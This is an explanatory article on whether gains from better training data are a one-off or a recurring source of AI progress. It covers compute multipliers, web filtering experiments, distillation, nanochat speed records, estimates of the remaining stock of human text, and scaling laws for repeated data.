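# Are gains from better training data one-off or a recurring source of AI progress?

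## What a one-off gain and a recurring gain would each look like

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting it, using an enormous amount of example text. Its ability depends on how much computing power its developers use, how they design the model and its training, and what the text contains. To improve the training data, developers throw out junk web pages, have models rewrite the remaining pages, pay doctors and programmers for worked answers, and build practice tasks that a program can mark. Each of these can reduce the computing power a model needs to reach a given ability.

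Researchers disagree about how long gains from better training data can continue. Some think most of the gains came from filtering a finite stock of human writing, which developers can do well only once and have largely finished. Others think rewritten text, model-generated text, expert work and automatically checked tasks keep producing new gains. Many forecasts depend on which view is right, because a forecaster who has watched training get more efficient every year must decide whether to assume the trend will continue.

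### Training, loss and benchmarks

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Developers split a corpus, a collection of training text, into tokens of about three quarters of an English word each, and the model tries to predict each token from those before it. A corpus can contain trillions of tokens, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Most open corpora draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers pass these pages through a filter, a rule or classifier that selects which documents to keep.

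A model's loss measures its error in predicting the next token. If the model gives the true next token probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 3 when p is one in twenty. Training adjusts the model to lower its average loss. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The stages after pretraining, called post-training, shape the model for particular tasks. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. Researchers measure the computation used in all these stages in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations, and call the total training compute.

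Loss is hard to use as a measure of data quality. Repetitive pages are easy to predict, so a model can reach a low loss on a bad corpus while learning little. Comparisons between corpora therefore tend to rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. These comparisons can only show that a corpus is better for what the benchmark tests.

### Compute multipliers and effective compute

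Suppose an old corpus needs 10 units of compute to bring a model to a score of 60% on some benchmark, and a new corpus needs 4. The compute multiplier of the new corpus is 10/4, or 2.5. For any chosen score s,

M(s) = C_old(s) / C_new(s),

where C(s) is the compute that a model needs to reach s on each corpus. Effective compute is actual training compute times the accumulated multiplier. A developer who spends 10 units on the new corpus has 25 units of effective compute, because matching the resulting model on the old corpus would take 25. If a later improvement brings a further multiplier of 2, and the two gains do not overlap, the accumulated multiplier is 5 and the same 10 units count as 50.

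The compute multiplier from a single change of corpus can be modest. FineWeb is a cleaned corpus of web pages, and FineWeb-Edu is a subset that favours educational material. For one model design, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) projects that training on FineWeb would take about 1.5 to 1.6 times as much compute as training on FineWeb-Edu to reach the same benchmark scores. People in the industry use "multiplier" more loosely. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, explains a 2× multiplier as getting the same result on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, and he includes gains from every source, such as model design and the efficient use of chips.

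A corpus's multiplier depends on the test and on the score s in the formula. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition model, had fallen 44-fold, but Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objects that such a figure depends heavily on the benchmark and the threshold. The improvements look small if the threshold is easy, since old methods could reach it with a little more compute. They seem to explain nearly everything if it is hard, because old methods might never have reached it with any amount of compute.

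Forecasts depend on how the multiplier changes over time. If training compute triples every year and the accumulated multiplier grows by half every year, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year. If the multiplier then stops growing, later models still benefit from the efficiency already gained, but effective compute goes back to tripling each year. A one-off gain raises the level of efficiency once and adds nothing to later growth, while a recurring gain comes from a source that developers can draw on again, so efficiency keeps growing.

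### Three histories that are hard to tell apart

Here are invented figures for the accumulated multiplier under three different histories.

| Year | One source with a ceiling | A source that renews itself | Three one-off gains in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
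| 7, if nobody finds a new method | 4.0 | 17.1 | 11.4 |

The source with a ceiling behaves like a filter on a fixed archive. The worst pages go first, so each later refinement has less bad text to remove. The self-renewing source gives a factor of 1.5 every year. In the last column, developers find a method that gives a factor of 1.8 in its first year, 1.25 in its second and no further gain afterwards. They then find two more methods just as good, one after the other, and after six years the total is the same as for the self-renewing source. Benchmark scores are noisy, and an outsider who had only those scores would probably draw the same straight line through both.

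Whether a series of one-off gains counts as recurring depends on where the next method would come from. According to *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, limited high-quality web text was a reason for progress to slow in 2025, but the overall pace held up because new techniques such as reinforcement learning arrived. This gives some support to the view that another method will follow, but it is only one case, and reinforcement learning was a big advance that the next method may not match.

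Growing compute can also make a single improvement look like a series of improvements. The best-documented example is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that its advantage over an older design, the LSTM, was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines that everyone switches to Transformers in 2018 and then only trains bigger models until 2025. If the advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold in that time, the usual method of estimation will report a tenfold improvement in algorithms over seven years in which no algorithm improved. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes the same error. A training corpus could also cause it, if the corpus helped large models more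 than small ones.

In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether curation, the choosing and weighting of training data, makes a model end up better or only gets it to the same place sooner. They trained models with 160 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned) on a corpus with seven parts, including books, code and Wikipedia, and used five published methods to choose the proportions. In one setting, the target was equal performance on all seven parts, which an even mixture already suited. The methods finished with perplexities (lower is better) between 19.66 and 20.17, against 19.71 for the even mixture, although one method had been ahead by 3.5 partway through. In another setting, the researchers left the Common Crawl part out of training and made it the target. Every method then reached a perplexity of 40 to 41,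 against 49 for the even mixture, and the lead showed no sign of shrinking at the largest training budget they tried.

Their explanation is that reweighting a fixed pool of data improves the end result only where the default mixture differs from what the evaluation rewards. Without such a gap, the benefit fades as training gets longer. The experiments stop at 1.1 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the claim that the larger gains persist is an extrapolation. Even if this explanation is right, a gain that persists as the training budget grows is still a one-off gain over the years. In their theory, the best mixture is the one that matches the target, so once developers have found it, further reweighting doesn't improve the end result. More gains of this kind would need new data or a new target. New targets do appear, for example when a developer who used to care about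 quiz questions starts to care about software engineering, and each one creates a new gap between the mixture and the target.

Several tests could help distinguish the three histories. Researchers could filter an already filtered corpus again, or rewrite pages with a newer model, and see whether the second round brings a multiplier close to the first. They could also split the yearly total by source, since a run of one-off gains would appear as several curves that each flatten. Training on the old and new corpora at several compute budgets would show whether a gain really comes from growing compute. For data that developers have to buy, the cost of further gains also matters. If each further factor of 1.5 costs ten times as much as the last, the gains will recur only as long as developers can afford them.

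Heavy spending on data is weaker evidence of recurring gains than it may seem. Byrnes describes the engineering that keeps chips busy as clusters grow. This work never ends because the hardware keeps changing, but the chips still deliver roughly the same share of their theoretical speed. Data teams could similarly work hard every year to fit data to new products and models without increasing the multiplier.

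### Catching up and advancing

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It produces some of the largest reported compute multipliers, and these are easy to misinterpret.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026), in *The Least Understood Driver of AI*, gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, using 3% of the compute it took to train BERT. By the usual accounting, that is a multiplier of about 33, but Ho notes that this accounting covers only the small model. Training both models took 103% of the compute used for BERT alone, so the method saves compute only for someone who already has the teacher.

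In another footnote, Ho points out that distillation does not raise the best ability available. If the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets a developer reproduce that model with much less compute, but spending 10^25 FLOP on a student would not produce a model better than the teacher. The formula for effective compute still multiplies 10^25 by 33, which implies a model that no one can build this way. Ho concludes that the definition partly fails once the data include distilled models.

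The first kind of progress is usually called catching up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks it by how the compute needed for a given level of ability falls over time. Advancing means raising the highest level that any model has reached. Catching up matters a great deal commercially. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from the news site Transformer, reports that smaller companies can multiply their compute severalfold by training on the outputs of the leading models, and that Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing so illicitly. Catching up also matters for safety, since a dangerous ability gets cheaper for everyone once it exists. But a 33-fold multiplier from distillation may be irrelevant to whether data keeps raising the highest level of ability.

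A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that the catch-up by small models was a one-off, because they jumped when distillation was invented and have since improved only as fast as the big ones. Byrnes replied that the cost of a fixed level of ability keeps falling even if the distillation method doesn't change. In his example, Alice distils an older model into 100 billion parameters, Bob distils a newer and better one into 40 billion, and the two students score the same, but Bob's is cheaper to run. Both seem to be right. The gain recurs, but its pace depends on how fast the teacher models improve, and something other than distillation has to improve them.

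The boundary is not perfectly clear. A model gives better answers when it thinks for longer, and developers can train the next model to give those answers quickly. The teacher is then the developer's own best model, given more time to think, and the student may outperform every earlier model. Ho is also unsure that distillation is irrelevant at the frontier, and thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

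### Who holds what

Beren Millidge is the main proponent of the claim that data drives most of the progress, and Ho regards his 2025 essay as the best argument for it. Forecasters commonly split AI progress into more compute and "algorithmic progress", which is whatever compute doesn't explain. Millidge thinks that most of this remainder is data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic (model-written) text, tailored to the tasks they want the model to perform. He compares Llama 2, an open model from 2023, with the later Qwen3, which has nearly the same design but is far more capable. He also points to how much laboratories pay for expert-written material. Surge AI, one seller of this material, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025, according to Ho.

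Millidge argues from experience in the field and offers no measurements. The spending shows that laboratories value the data, but not how much compute it saves them. Qwen3 had more data as well as better data. He proposed an experiment that would train old and new model designs on old and new corpora at equal compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) has since reported a small version of this experiment, in which new data produced a larger gain than new designs.

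Millidge says less about the future, but he suggests in passing that the cheap improvements from data may be slowing while changes to algorithms begin to matter more. He expects that covering every human skill with expert demonstrations and custom-built tasks would be slow and extremely expensive, which made him somewhat more inclined to think that human-level AI is further off. His view doesn't fully support either side, because he credits data with most past progress but expects further progress to cost much more.

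Patel and Han come closest to the view that data gains draw on a finite stock, but only for curation. Most of the corpora they tested are different selections from the same Common Crawl, which they call the "consumption of a finite stock". They did not test synthetic data or expert work, so their results don't show that data gains are over. They write that the main driver of progress in pretraining will stall if gains from synthetic data turn out to be limited, but that they have no active reason to think they will be.

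Byrnes thinks expert data and distillation have real effects. He argues that companies would hardly spend billions of dollars a year on expert data if it did not improve their best models, and that data that improves a model at fixed compute should also lower the compute needed for a fixed result. He says he does not know how large this effect on training efficiency is. In a rough check on nanochat, a small open model that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 at about one six-hundredth of the cost, he guesses that better data contributed a factor of 8 to the 600-fold reduction. That guess covers only the effect of filtering, not of expert data or distillation, because the better data was FineWeb-Edu, which replaced pages that Reddit users had linked to.

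Ho emphasizes better data and improvements that grow with scale, but doubts that either explanation fully fits the numbers. Models improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which he finds easier to explain by better data. He also suggests that if much of software progress depends on ever larger training runs, a shortage of compute would hold it back. Data might be an exception, which would matter a lot for the recurring view. Developers could perhaps make very fast progress just by building better RL environments. An RL environment consists of a task, a setting in which a model attempts it, and a verifier, which is the program or other judge that scores the attempt. Ho does not claim to know how much progress this would allow, and he notes that improvements in data might depend on scale too.

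Forethought expects progress from better training data to slow, but not stop, at a "human-quality ceiling", which is roughly the best data that developers can extract from human experts or from things humans have built. Filtering and most expert work have lifted training data towards that ceiling. To go above it, an AI system would have to construct better examples than any it has seen. Forethought thinks this is harder but possible, and says that some RL environments already do it. Its argument assumes that the extra difficulty is about the same at every later step. This is the assumption most open to doubt, since nobody has much experience of data from above the ceiling. Forethought does mention one check that is available now. In many areas the data is already close to the human level, and if progress in those areas has not slowed, the effect of the ceiling is probably small.

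## Filtering the web, 2019 to 2025

The view that gains from better data are bounded and mostly used up rests mainly on evidence from filtering. Filtering is also the easiest kind of data work to study, because several teams have published their datasets with tests of the steps that produced them.

### How a modern filter works

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) describe one of the most thoroughly tested filters. They started with everything Common Crawl had collected before 2023, about 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens. Their filtered corpus, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the original. To compare filtering methods, they trained the same model with the same settings on each candidate corpus and averaged its results on 22 tasks. This average, called Core, is scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

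Before filtering web pages, developers have to extract the text from each page's code, which also contains menus, adverts and scripts. Many open corpora use text that Common Crawl has already extracted. Li and colleagues tried two stricter extraction programs. The Core score of a model with 1.4 billion parameters rose from 20.7 to 24.1 with the first program and 24.5 with the second. They chose the first because it runs eight times faster.

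Simple rules then remove the obvious junk. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) reports that C4, an early corpus, was built using a language detector and a rule that dropped lines not ending in punctuation. Later pipelines also block certain web addresses and remove boilerplate, the standard text repeated across pages. Li and colleagues took their rules from RefinedWeb, which scored best of the four existing corpora they tried.

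Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. The same article can appear on hundreds of sites, and a model trained on every copy may memorize it instead of learning something more general. Li and colleagues compared a method that matches short fingerprints of documents with one that keeps a compact record of text already processed. The Core scores were almost the same, so the researchers used the second method, which scales better to very large collections.

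The last step, filtering with a quality classifier, brought the largest gain. Li and colleagues used fastText, a simple program that judges a page by its words and word pairs. They trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, and half were examples of what they wanted, which were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. They then scored every page with the classifier and kept the top 10%.

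The choice of good examples mattered a lot. A model with 6.9 billion parameters had a Core score of 41.0 with these examples and 35.7 with Wikipedia articles. Keeping the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10% lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.7. More elaborate methods, such as asking a language model whether each page is helpful, did worse than fastText. Human ratings of page quality were also a poor guide to which pages help a model.

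A classifier trained on questions and answers might select pages that contain the test questions. Li and colleagues checked this for two benchmarks by deleting the matching passages and retraining. The scores rose slightly, so leaked answers probably don't explain the gain. The classifier may still select more text that resembles the tests in style, and the team chose it partly by its Core score, so its advantage on that score is probably somewhat overstated.

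To build FineWeb-Edu, researchers asked a language model to grade a sample of pages for educational value, then trained a smaller classifier to predict the grades. In Li and colleagues' tests, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 41.9 after training on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, and 44.1 after training on half as many tokens of DCLM-Baseline. On this score, DCLM-Baseline has a compute multiplier of more than 2 over FineWeb-Edu.

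The same team tested whether hand-picked sources still help once the web pages are well filtered. They replaced a third of each corpus with a mixture of Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange, and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters.

| Web corpus | Core score alone | Core score with hand-picked sources |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| RedPajama, web pages only | 24.0 | 25.7 |
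| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 |

Adding a good classifier improved results far more than all the earlier refinements of the rules. Once it was added, the hand-picked sources slightly lowered scores on these tests. This is some evidence of a ceiling, because a method that used to help had stopped helping. But the tests mostly cover language understanding, and Li and colleagues say that models trained on DCLM-Baseline do less well on code and mathematics. Hand-picked sources might still help there.

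The total gain over older corpora can be large. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and scores 49.2 on Core. A model of the same size scored 48.9 after training on 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, which took about one seventh of the compute. The training methods differed, so the sevenfold reduction in compute is not purely due to better data.

### Six years of corpora in one experiment

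Patel and Han tried to separate the effects of data from those of model design over a longer period. They took one public corpus and one published model recipe, meaning the model's design and training method, for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the corpora from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

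They trained models on different combinations of recipe and corpus, with compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs. At each budget they tried several model sizes, since the same compute can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions.

At 10^19 FLOPs, the newest corpus had a multiplier of 12.0 over the oldest, and the newest recipe had one of 3.7. These are equivalent to yearly factors of 1.51 for data and 1.24 for recipes. Under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of this size uses fewer than 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText can supply that many without repetition, so the factor of 12 must come from better text rather than more text.

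The yearly average includes at least one step backwards. The Pile, a corpus drawn from 22 sources including medical papers, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that little of this material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. They also expect The Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger training runs because it contains far more text. A different choice of corpus for each year could therefore have given quite different yearly gains.

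### Why 12.0 times 3.7 is not the total

If the two gains were independent, the newest corpus and the newest recipe together would give a multiplier of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. Patel and Han measured the joint gain directly and found a factor of 1.57 a year, which compounds to about 15 over six years, or about a third of the expected gain.

Noise probably doesn't explain all of this gap. Even at the low ends of their error ranges, the separate gains multiply to about 26, while the high end of the range for the joint gain is about 20. But the ranges cover only one standard deviation, and Patel and Han warn that the uncertainty about the recipes is larger than their error bars suggest.

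The result looks odd because the paper also describes the gains as mostly independent, since one fixed effect for each recipe plus one for each corpus explains 88% of the variation in scores. But when effects add in scores, their multipliers multiply only if a tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points everywhere, which may not hold for very small models. To reach a multiplier of 44, the newest recipe and corpus would have to match the 2019 pair's best score with about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOPs. That is enough to train a model of perhaps 40 million parameters, which might score close to guessing on multiple-choice questions however good its training text was. Another possible explanation is that newer recipes and cleaner text partly fix the same problem, for example if a better training method wastes less effort on messy pages. The experiment does not settle which explanation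 is right.

The overlap makes the contribution of data depend on the order of the improvements. If the new corpus comes first, it contributes a factor of 12, and the new recipe then adds only 15/12, or 1.25. If the recipe comes first, it contributes 3.7, and the corpus then adds about 4. A research proposal on the funding site Manifund suggests splitting such gains with a Shapley decomposition, which averages over the possible orders. For multipliers, the natural average is the geometric mean. If both separate figures start from the 2019 pair, this gives

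data: √(12.0 × 15/3.7) ≈ 7.0

recipes: √(3.7 × 15/12.0) ≈ 2.1

so data contributes about 1.38 a year instead of 1.51. Data still accounts for most of the joint gain. But a forecaster who used 1.51 and 1.24 as separate factors would overstate six years of progress threefold.

Patel and Han acknowledge that their result might not carry over to other settings. The biggest gap is in scale. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) cites estimates of about 5 × 10^25 FLOPs for GPT-4, five million times Patel and Han's largest budget. Small models gain a lot from clean text because they have little capacity to spare for junk. Patel and Han suspect that a large model can absorb everything remotely useful, including junk. A strict filter could even hurt a large model by leaving so little text that the model has to train on it dozens of times.

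They also point out that different data would do better on benchmarks for coding or problem solving, and that they did not test synthetic data. Their factor of 12 is therefore good evidence that curating web pages greatly helped small models on easy questions, but much weaker evidence about frontier models.

### How much is left in the same pages

A simple model shows why filtering should have a ceiling. Suppose that a share f of an archive's tokens teach a model something useful and the rest teach it nothing. A model of fixed size that reads everything spends only a share f of its compute on useful text, so a perfect filter has a multiplier of

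M = 1/f.

Villalobos and colleagues think that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. If the rest were worthless, perfect filtering would raise the useful share of the data by a factor of between 2.5 and 10. Once an imperfect filter has raised that share to 80%, further filtering can raise it by at most a factor of 1.25.

Real filters can do better than this model allows. OpenWebText was already filtered, and the best corpora still reached a multiplier of 12 over it. Useful pages must therefore differ greatly in how much they teach, so a filter can gain by choosing the best of them as well as by removing junk. This gain is also limited, because developers run short of excellent pages, but nobody knows exactly where the limit is. In the 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues considered data selection unpromising because its gains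 tended to be "modest". One of their examples was a pruning method that helped less than tripling the amount of data. Patel and Han's later result suggests that this view was too pessimistic, at least for small models.

The best direct test of whether filtering can be repeated comes from *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), the newest corpus in Patel and Han's series. To find out which text helps a model without using much compute, the team took a model already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and trained it on another 10 billion, 30% of which came from the text under test. They judged the text by how much the model improved. This took about 110 hours of processor time, compared with 1,200 for training a small model from scratch.

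Wang and colleagues then trained a classifier on the best examples and used its choices to train the next classifier, hoping that each round would improve on the last. The first round helped, but later rounds brought no further improvement, and some made the resulting model worse. They concluded that the starting examples mattered more than repeated refinement.

They did find one way to keep improving, which was to use only the pages that several classifiers all selected, but this uses up text faster. They selected their English corpus of about 1 trillion tokens from FineWeb, which has 15 trillion. They also report that FineWeb-Edu's advantage over FineWeb depends on the length of training. FineWeb-Edu led on a test of everyday reasoning after 8 billion tokens, but by 380 billion FineWeb led on that test and on others like it. With enough compute, it may even be best not to filter at all.

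In *TBDFILTERING*, a more recent paper, Busa-Fekete and colleagues at Google group similar pages and ask a language model to grade a sample from each group. If the grades are nearly all good or nearly all bad, they keep or discard the whole group. If the grades are mixed, they split the group and try again. Models with up to 4 billion parameters did clearly better when trained on the selected pages than on random ones. The method also outperformed the FineWeb-Edu approach, but the researchers call that comparison inconclusive because the two methods used different language models as graders. Much of the advance is that the method needs fewer grades, which reduces the computation needed for filtering but doesn't necessarily improve the corpus.

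These results are consistent with shrinking gains from each new filter, but they don't establish that the gains are shrinking. The comparisons use different models and tests, and no series of tests compares each new filter with the previous one at a large scale.

### Dataset swaps in nanochat

The nanochat project provides a second, smaller series. Its creator, Andrej Karpathy, keeps a public record of how quickly a machine with eight processors can train a model that matches GPT-2's Core score. Better data is one of several ways to reduce that time. These are the early records from nanochat and its *Leaderboard*.

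| Date in 2026 | Main change | Hours to match GPT-2 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Starting point, with FineWeb-Edu as the corpus | 3.04 | |
| 2 February | Less precise but faster arithmetic | 2.91 | 1.04 |
| 5 February | More text in each training step | 2.76 | 1.05 |
| 4 March | ClimbMix replaces FineWeb-Edu | 2.02 | 1.37 |
| 9 March | Changes found by an automated research program | 1.80 | 1.12 |

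Changing the corpus saved about 44 minutes, more than the other changes combined. Karpathy had earlier tried many times to replace FineWeb-Edu, with FineWeb, DCLM and the corpus behind the Olmo models, and each attempt had made the results worse. Someone who judged from those attempts alone would have concluded that better data had stopped producing gains.

DCLM's failure is surprising because it clearly beat FineWeb-Edu on the same Core score in Li and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that Karpathy had tuned his other settings while using FineWeb-Edu. Another is that the best corpus can change with scale. Karpathy's runs use about 4 × 10^19 FLOPs, close to the smallest size that Li and colleagues tested. Their ranking of ten curation methods at that size had a correlation of 0.84 with the ranking for 7-billion-parameter models, compared with 0.98 for the ranking at about 3 billion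 parameters.

NVIDIA built ClimbMix using *CLIMB*, a method that sorts documents into groups by meaning and then searches for the best proportions of each group. It tests some mixtures on a small model, and a predictor uses the results to suggest others. The final corpus has 400 billion tokens. The nanochat result doesn't separate the benefit of this search from that of the text that went into it.

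The speed-up of 1.37 is also rough. Karpathy switched to a slightly smaller model in the same update. He then ran the new version seven times, and although the average just beat GPT-2, three runs fell short. Even changing the order of the training files made a noticeable difference.

For the longer period since GPT-2, multiplying Byrnes's guess of 8 by the gain from ClimbMix gives 11, close to Patel and Han's 12 from a similar starting corpus. The agreement is weak evidence, though. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* splits the 600-fold fall in cost into guesses of 8 for data, 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms and 2.5 for other optimizations, so if one of the other guesses is too low, the factor for data is too high.

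A factor of 8 over seven years averages about 1.35 a year, so the switch to ClimbMix was worth roughly one average year of data progress. This is evidence that curation was still producing gains in 2025. The next corpus may not bring as much, and the long run of failed replacements suggests that good ones are rare.

Automation might speed up the search for better data. Patel and Han report that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that many past improvements in training data look like ones automated researchers could find by changing the data, training a model and checking whether it improves. But if they are searching a fixed archive, a faster search also runs out of improvements to find sooner. Data progress could speed up for a while and then slow down more sharply.

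### How much more human text there is

Strict filtering makes the supply of text more important. Villalobos and colleagues assume that training repeatedly on the same text can be worth up to five times as much data, so DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens could be worth up to 19 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a training run of about 10^26 FLOPs, only twice the estimate they cite for GPT-4. A developer who wants to train a much larger model at the same ratio has to loosen the filter or find more pages.

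More pages do exist. Villalobos and colleagues put Common Crawl at about 130 trillion tokens and the whole indexed web, the part that search engines cover, at 510 trillion. The second figure is very uncertain, ranging from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Li and colleagues' count for Common Crawl is larger, which may be partly because they measured it before deduplication. After adjusting for quality and repeated use in training, Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the effective stock was about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). Llama 3, one of the largest disclosed training runs at the time, used 15 trillion.

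The stock of web text grows slowly. The amount of text on an average page rises by 2–4% a year, but pages also disappear, and the size of Google's index seems to have stayed roughly constant for a decade. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the total grows by 0–10% a year. Even at 10%, the indexed web would gain about 51 trillion tokens a year, of which perhaps 5 to 20 trillion would pass a filter. Meanwhile, the datasets developers use had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues expected a single training run to use the entire effective stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate.

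This date has changed before. The 2022 version of the estimate put the stock of high-quality text at only 10 trillion tokens and projected that developers would use it up by 2024. The later estimate was about 30 times larger because of two findings: carefully filtered web pages were at least as good as books and papers, and models could tolerate training on the same text several times. Better filtering had therefore increased the amount of usable text as well as its quality. The number of pages is finite, but the usable share depends on developers' methods, so any estimate of the limit could change again.

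Private text is the largest untapped source of training data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging services each hold about a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion). Using all of it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. It would also violate people's privacy and probably bring legal challenges, and no single company controls all the platforms. Paying people to write isn't realistic at this scale either. Ten million people typing all day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

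PDFs, which hold many of the world's reports, manuals and academic papers, are another possible source. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, a new source must add nearly 8% to the effective stock, or about 23 trillion tokens, to postpone the shortage by one month. That is more text than Llama 3's training set, so PDFs would have to supply a huge amount to matter through volume alone. They could matter more through quality, if they contain specialist knowledge that web pages lack. The tests with hand-picked sources offer little support for this, since scientific papers and books were part of the mixture that lowered DCLM-Baseline's score. However, those tests used easy questions, which are a poor way to detect specialist knowledge.

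If developers run out of new human text, they can still make progress for a while by training larger models on the same amount of text, although each increase in size then helps less. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with 300 trillion tokens, this could improve models as much as a further hundredfold increase in compute would with unlimited data, after which the gains level off.

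## Training on the unfiltered web

A strict filter is most useful when developers have far more text than a model can read during training. The largest runs now have the opposite problem. The compute for a training run is approximately

C = 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model reads, counting repeats. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, put current frontier runs at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size reads about 41 trillion tokens, nearly 11 times as many as DCLM-Baseline contains. Developers often train smaller models on more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run afterwards. At 600 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Mohri and colleagues take from the language model DeepSeek V4, the same compute would cover DCLM-Baseline about 59 times.

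The developer can either repeat the good pages or loosen the filter and add worse ones. The better choice depends on how fast pages lose value with repetition.

### What a repeated page is worth

One full pass through a corpus is called an epoch. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that a language model could train on the same text for about four epochs before it did noticeably worse than a model given the same amount of fresh text. They built this into a scaling law, which is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its data. As *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains, their law replaces the raw token count with an effective one that levels off as repeats pile up. If a corpus has D tokens and the model makes r further passes after the first, the effective count is

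D_eff = D × [1 + R(1 − e^(−r/R))].

The first few repeats are worth almost as much as fresh text, but repeating a corpus can never make it worth more than 1 + R times its size. If R is 15, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, ten are worth 7.8 and forty are worth 14.9.

Later work suggests that this is too generous. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) gave models only 200 million tokens and as much compute as they could use. After enough epochs the loss started to rise, because the models were memorizing the text. In the 2023 formula, more repetition never raises the loss, so it can't represent this result. Kim and colleagues note that the formula's creators left out most of the runs in which the loss rose.

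Kim and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay partly solves this problem. Weight decay pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, which makes memorization harder. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss kept falling as the models grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. Kim and colleagues estimate that the combined method matches the standard recipe with about a fifth of the text, though it needs far more compute.

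The value of repeats also seems to fall as models get bigger. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) used the same formula but let R vary with model size and the amount of fresh text per parameter. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, they estimated R at about 4 for a model with 600 million parameters, 2 for 3 billion and 0.6 for 70 billion. By these estimates, no amount of repetition could make a corpus more useful to a 70-billion-parameter model than 1.6 times as much fresh text. But the largest model they trained had 600 million parameters, so the last two values are extrapolations, and the error ranges are wide.

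Most of this work used dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many components. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, compared the two designs with 80 million parameters active on each token. Repeating the data eight times did little harm to the dense model, but the mixtures of experts began to degrade at four repeats. By 32 repeats they did worse than the dense model, which they usually outperform. The damage depended on the total number of parameters, including the inactive ones, which suggests that repetition would be especially harmful to very large mixtures of experts.

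### How strict a filter should be

If repeated examples lose value, the best filter depends on the compute budget. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini et al., 2024) showed this for models that learn to match images with captions. The dataset had 128 million image-caption pairs, and a popular filter kept about 10% of them. When training covered 128 million examples, the filter raised average accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. Past 450 million examples, the model trained on the unfiltered pairs was better. By then, the model trained on the filtered pairs had seen each one more than 30 times.

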